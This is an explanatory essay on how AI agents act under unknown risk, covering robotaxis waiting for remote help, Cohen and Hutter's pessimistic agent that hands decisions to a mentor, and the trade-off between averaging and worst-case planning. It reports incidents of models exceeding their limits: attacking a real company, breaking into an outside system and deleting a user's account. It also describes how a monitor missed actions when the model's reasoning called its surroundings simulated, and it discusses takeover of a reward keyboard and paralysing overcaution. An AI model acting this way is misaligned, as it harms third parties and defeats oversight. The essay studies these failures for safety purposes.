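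Stopping to ask for help is a careful choice for one car, but hundreds of cars doing it can block a city. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. At 500 requests an hour, the cars hardly wait. At 700, the queue grows by 100 an hour, and after three hours a new request takes half an hour to reach the front. The real backlog also built up over time. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars had few problems early in the power cut, and that their requests mounted by the evening.

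Lehman and colleagues had warned that copies of one policy may all fail in the same rare conditions. In San Francisco, the robotaxis could mostly handle the junctions, but they became unsure at the same time and all relied on the same kind of help. Stanford CIS notes that some also blocked others, which is hard to resolve with a system that treats each car as independent. In Fortune (2025), the safety researcher Philip Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

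Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it operated on a smaller scale. Its main remedy was to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The number of remote workers available still matters if the next surprise is something other than a power cut. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo director said the company could add remote workers as demand rose, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes city supervisors as sceptical.

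### Handing over to a mentor

People could keep up with an agent's questions more easily if it asked fewer of them as it learned. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that does this. It can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so do the values of plans. Before each action, the agent goes through these steps:

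1. It updates the probabilities of its world models by Bayes' rule. Each model predicts what the agent will observe and earn if it acts in a certain way.
2. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds β, a number such as 0.95 that the designer chooses.
3. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected return under any of the models it kept. It prefers the plan for which this figure is highest, and the figure for that plan is Y.
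4. It draws one world model at random according to the probabilities, and in the same way draws one guess about how the mentor behaves. It then calculates X, the return from acting like that mentor in that world.
5. It hands over to the mentor if X exceeds Y plus a random positive number, or if Y is zero. Otherwise it follows its own plan.

Suppose the agent has three models, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A new plan would return 0.9 in the first, 0.6 in the second and 0 in the third, while a familiar plan would return 0.5 in all of them. With β at 0.95, the agent keeps only the first two models, so it values the new plan at 0.6 and prefers it. With β at 0.98, it keeps all three, so it values the new plan at 0 and prefers the familiar one.

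In the second case Y is 0.5. If the agent's random draw gives an estimate of 0.9 for what the mentor would earn, the agent hands over when the random number in step 5 is below 0.4. If that number is spread evenly between 0 and 2, this happens 20 per cent of the time.

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns any event that has not happened before. The probability that the agent ever makes the event happen for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

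(1 − β) ÷ (c × w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true world model, and c × w is the prior probability of an altered copy that matches the true model until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

The proof relies on the altered copy, which makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens, so no earlier evidence can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the copy will probably always be among the models the agent keeps. Any plan that causes the event immediately then has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan, or hands over if every plan has a worst case of zero. Nobody needs to describe the catastrophe in advance, because the agent's models include an altered copy for every event that a program can check within set limits on time and memory.

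The guarantee may require extreme caution. If w and c are both 0.01, keeping the probability below 1 per cent requires a β of 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first, which should raise w, the probability of the true model. If w rises to 0.9, a β of 0.99991 is enough.

The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models. Infra-Bayesianism tries to avoid this assumption, called realizability. People must be able to trust the mentor not to cause the catastrophe, and the design assumes that the mentor answers immediately, unlike Waymo's remote workers during the power cut. For a rich set of models, no computer could do the calculations exactly.

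Two further results also assume that the mentor's policy is among the agent's guesses and that true rewards never fall below some positive amount. Under these assumptions, the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor, and its chance of handing over to the mentor falls towards zero. Cohen and Hutter can't say how long this takes. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth a half, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

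The agent can therefore improve on its mentor, but the theorem applies to good and bad events alike. The first use of an effective drug is as unprecedented as the first poisoning, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave both to the mentor.

### Frightening and comforting hypotheses

The altered copy works as a veto, which someone could abuse. Suppose a purchasing agent expects to save 10 by buying from supplier A or 6 by buying from supplier B. B's salesman publishes a report that A's parts may fail, at a loss of 100, and the agent gives the report a 1 per cent chance of being true. An expected-value agent values A at

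0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9

and still buys from A. A worst-case agent that includes the report among its possibilities values A at −100 and buys from B. If A's salesman then publishes a similar report about B, the worst-case agent buys from neither.

Cohen and Hutter's β offers some protection against scare stories, because the agent may drop a claim that has little evidence behind it. But a β of 0.999999, which protects the agent from unlisted catastrophes, also requires it to keep every model with a probability above one in a million, and almost any scare story meets that threshold.

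An agent can become paralysed without outside interference if it treats disaster as possible after every action. Cohen and Hutter's agent would hand over to its mentor, but a worst-case agent without a mentor would have no reason to prefer any action. Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

Exaggerated warnings can mislead expected-value agents too. If B's salesman claimed a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, a 1 per cent chance of it would be enough to make such an agent drop A. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger makes a threat so large that even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else. Limiting how bad any outcome can be, as Cohen and Hutter do, reduces this problem for expected-value agents, but an agent that plans for the worst case can still reject an option because of one unlikely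 outcome.

A comforting hypothesis can also influence what an agent does. Anthropic tested whether a second model, which reads transcripts to find dangerous behaviour, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, which repeatedly described the surroundings as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent. Someone who wanted a model's help with an attack might deliberately tell it that its surroundings were simulated. Lehman and colleagues point out that a prompt that gets past one copy's safety rules may work on every other copy.

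### Comparing the options

An agent facing unknown odds can do several things besides choosing between an average and a worst case.

| Option | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Act on a best estimate | A prior that takes the real danger seriously | A wrong estimate causes a large loss before the agent can correct it |
| Plan for the worst case | Sensible limits on what counts as possible | The agent gives up useful actions, or someone adds a false danger |
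| Gather information | Safe tests and an unbiased reading of the results | The test does the damage, or the agent explains the results away |
| Ask | Someone who knows more and can answer in time | Requests pile up, or the agent doesn't realise it should ask |
| Decline | A way to stop and a safe state to stop in | Useful work goes undone, or stopping creates a new danger |

One of the models in the Anthropic incidents, an internal research model, spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It read 31 per cent of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, while a separate copy that saw the same evidence piece by piece put the figure at 66 per cent. When investigators replayed this stage, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75 per cent of the time. More tests would have been little help to a model that interpreted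 the results this way.

An agent can ask for clarification only if it notices that something is unclear. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack, and it questioned that assumption in only 1.5 per cent of replays. When investigators asked who had given permission, it acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted.

Training can also discourage questions. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and chose the one its employees found more usable. The rewards for that version penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, and its training left out some early tasks designed to teach limits. Anthropic now considers that omission a mistake.

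Giving agents a proper way to decline a task sometimes worked. In replays, investigators gave the internal research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty. The model always used it within four turns of finding that its original target had gone offline. When the replay began later, while the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up during its own incident, but the command failed because of a configuration error. It tried seven more times during the run, and also broke into an outside system.

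Stopping can be unsafe even when the stop command works. A program can usually end a task without harming anyone, but a car that stops in a junction may block an ambulance. Designers therefore need to decide where an agent can safely stop before they teach it to stop when unsure.

### The case for averaging

None of these failures proves that an agent needs a special rule for unknown odds. An expected-value agent with a broad prior and realistic estimates of losses can compare acting, asking and declining in a single calculation. For example, an action might earn 10 if it is safe and lose 100 if it is dangerous. The agent can ask someone who knows whether the action is safe, but waiting for the answer reduces the payoff.

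| Chance of danger | Cost of waiting | Value of acting | Value of asking | Value of declining | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 0 | Ask |
| 5% | 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0 | Act |
| 20% | 6 | −12 | 2 | 0 | Ask |
| 50% | 6 | −45 | −1 | 0 | Decline |

A car that used this calculation and took the length of the queue into account would ask less often as a backlog grew, but would still ask about the more dangerous junctions. A car with a fixed rule to ask whenever it was unsure would ask regardless of the backlog or the danger.

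An expected-value agent would have been cautious enough in the trap-bandit test in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) if it had given danger a modest prior probability. A company that runs thousands of small, independent jobs will also earn close to the average per job. Guarding every job against its worst case would lower that average and add little safety.

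The weak point is the chance of danger, which someone has to supply. If the penalty for waiting is 6, an agent should act when the chance of danger is 5 per cent and decline when it is 50 per cent. If the evidence is consistent with both figures, the agent should report that its choice depends on which is right.

Averaging also gives little protection from dangers that nobody thought of. In Cohen and Hutter's setting, an altered copy with a probability of 0.0001 can lower an expected-value agent's estimate for a plan by at most 0.0001, so the agent would cause the unprecedented event for any larger gain. If the pessimistic agent keeps the copy, it would not cause the event for any gain.

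An expected-value agent may even have a reason to run a dangerous experiment. Cohen and Hutter give an informal example in which operators type an agent's reward at a keyboard. If the agent is unsure whether its reward depends on the operators' satisfaction or on whatever number someone types, it could find out by taking over the keyboard. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave the keyboard alone, because it would judge the takeover by the less favourable model, in which the operators are dissatisfied and the reward is low.

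A designer can set different rules for reversible and irreversible actions. A coding agent could rely on its best estimate when it edits a file it can restore, but need permission before it deletes a customer's only copy of a database. People would have fewer requests to answer, and a false alarm about an ordinary edit would do little damage. This depends on recognising which actions are irreversible, but Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a real user's account while still treating the task as an exercise.
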